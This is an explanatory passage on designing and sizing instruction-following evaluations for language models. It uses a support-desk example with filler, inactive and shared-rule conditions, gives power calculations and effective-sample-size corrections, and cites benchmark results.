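For example, a test based on a support desk like Aperica's can combine the two approaches. For each user query, the model writes a short message to the user and fills in a ticket with 16 fields, such as device, office and urgency. The tester draws 32 rules for the query. Sixteen concern the message, such as a limit of 100 words or a closing question. The other 16 each concern one ticket field, such as writing the office as a three-letter code. One of the message rules is the target, and the tester measures how often the model follows it as the rest of the prompt changes.

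The basic comparison needs three versions of each prompt: the target rule alone, the target rule with filler, and the target rule with other rules. The filler is as long as the other rules but requires nothing. If $r$ is the rate at which the model follows the target rule, then

$$r_{\text{alone}}-r_{\text{together}}=(r_{\text{alone}}-r_{\text{filler}})+(r_{\text{filler}}-r_{\text{together}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of the other rules. Filler should resemble the rest of the prompt, for example notes on how the help desk is organised, because a model can ignore random text too easily. MERA also includes some background notes that describe a formatting habit the actual requirements override.

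Two more versions divide up the second bracket. The table describes all five for a total of 16 rules, with invented results:

| Version | What accompanies the target rule | Target rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | 96% |
| Filler | Background text as long as 15 rules | 95% |
| Inactive | 15 rules whose conditions aren't met | 93% |
| Separate | 15 rules, each about a different ticket field | 92% |
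| Shared | 15 rules about the same message | 85% |

All five versions ask for the same message and the same ticket, so the amount of writing stays about equal. Inactive rules give the model more rules to read and sort without changing which replies are correct. Rules about ticket fields add work but don't further restrict the message. The other rules limit how the model can write the message only in the last version, and that step accounts for seven of the 11 points lost in this example. The company would therefore gain little from shortening the prompt and should instead look at which rules about the message it could drop or loosen.

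To see how performance changes with the number of rules, the tester uses prompts with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rules. Each count above one has two versions, one with filler and one with a mixture of message rules and field rules. Doubling the count covers a wide range in few steps and keeps most of the steps at low counts, where some models already decline.

If the tester builds the full set of 32 rules first and takes every smaller set from it, one valid answer to the full set proves that every set can be satisfied, because a reply that follows all 32 rules also follows any 8 of them. That answer must also not act on any inactive rules.

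Several details decide whether the results mean anything:

- **The target rule changes.** With 20 different target rules, each used for 34 queries, one unusual rule can't determine the result, as line length did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **The model doesn't already comply by default.** If support replies are nearly always under 100 words, a limit of 100 words tests nothing. MERA collected 162 answers written without requirements and kept only types of requirement that at most 15% of them met by accident. In *Harness-IF*, all 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual habits. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 78.6%, seven points below its overall rate.
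- **Conditional rules are active for some queries and inactive for others.** A model that never reads a rule passes whenever the rule is inactive, and a model that always applies it passes whenever it is active. The tester should credit the rule only when the model gets both kinds of query right.
- **The order is random.** Purpura and colleagues generated 765,472 prompts with shuffled instructions and then sampled 4,000, so that each instruction appeared about equally often in short and long lists. A tester who also records each rule's position can check for a bias towards early or late rules.

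The results should include both the per-instruction rate and the all-satisfied rate. When the rules are easy, a high per-instruction rate can hide how often a model breaks at least one of them. When the rules are harder, the all-satisfied rate soon reaches zero and no longer distinguishes models. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several turns, it reached zero for most models after six turns.

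The results should also include the rate for each type of rule. MERA combines these rates with a geometric mean, which falls sharply when one of them is very low. A model that always follows nine types of rule but follows a tenth only 10% of the time has an ordinary average of 91% and a geometric mean of 79%.

Even this design covers only single replies. It would need long conversations to show whether a model still follows a rule at the fortieth message after seeing it once, and real tools to show whether an agent follows the rules while working. The company should also run its actual prompt on real queries, because a controlled test built from its rules can miss what makes the real prompt difficult.

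### How many prompts the test needs

A small test can easily miss a difference that matters. Suppose the tester wants to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 85%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of prompts needed in each condition is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

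The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. With $p_1=0.90$ and $p_2=0.85$, it is $0.09+0.1275=0.2175$, and

$$n=\frac{7.85\times 0.2175}{0.0025}\approx 680$$

Because the difference is squared, smaller differences need far more data. Telling 90% from 88% takes about 3,800 prompts per condition. In the table of invented results, 680 prompts would be enough to establish the seven-point drop at the last step, but the earlier drops of one or two points could all be due to chance.

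Using the same queries in every condition can reduce the number of queries needed, because a hard query is then hard in both conditions and the comparison depends only on queries whose result changes. If 7.5% of queries pass only in the easier condition and 2.5% pass only in the harder one, the difference is still five points, but about 310 queries are enough. The tester can't know these percentages in advance, so 680 is a sensible number to plan for.

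The design above has 14 conditions: one with the target rule alone, ten for the larger counts, and the inactive, separate and shared versions at 16 rules. With 680 queries, that makes 9,520 replies per model. To measure consistency, the tester could run 100 of the queries nine more times in each of two conditions, the target rule alone and all 32 rules, which adds 1,800 replies. With this many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance, so the tester should choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

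### Why shared templates count for less

The calculation assumes that the 680 prompts are independent. They would not be if a tester wrote 34 queries and made 20 versions of each by changing the name, the device and the office. If "My laptop won't connect to the printer in Leeds" is easy, the same query about a tablet in Lyon is probably easy too, so testing the second adds little information.

Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always give the same result. For $N$ prompts in groups of $m$, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision is

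$$N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 680 prompts come from 34 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.2 within each template, they are equivalent to $680/4.8$, or about 142, independent prompts. Making more versions of each template adds little, because 34 templates at this correlation can never be equivalent to more than $34/0.2=170$ independent prompts. Using the same templates in both conditions removes part of the problem, since much of each template's difficulty cancels out, but added rules can still affect some templates more than others.

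AgentIF's 707 prompts come from 50 agents, so about 14 prompts share each system prompt. If the correlation between results on prompts that share a system prompt were also 0.2, the 707 prompts would give about as much statistical precision as 195 independent ones.

*Harness-IF* includes 40,104 verdicts on individual rules, or about 3,300 per model, but they all come from the same 60 tasks. If the verdicts were independent, a gap like the 2.8 points between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 would be more than three times its standard error and would look conclusive. But with error margins that account for the shared tasks, the benchmark couldn't separate any two neighbouring models in its ranking.

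Repeated runs of one prompt are related in the same way, as are the 34 queries that share a target rule in the worked design. Testing 20 target rules can justify a conclusion about those 20, but a claim about support rules in general would need more rules. Once a tester has enough repeats to estimate consistency, adding new user problems and new rules is more useful than running the old ones again.
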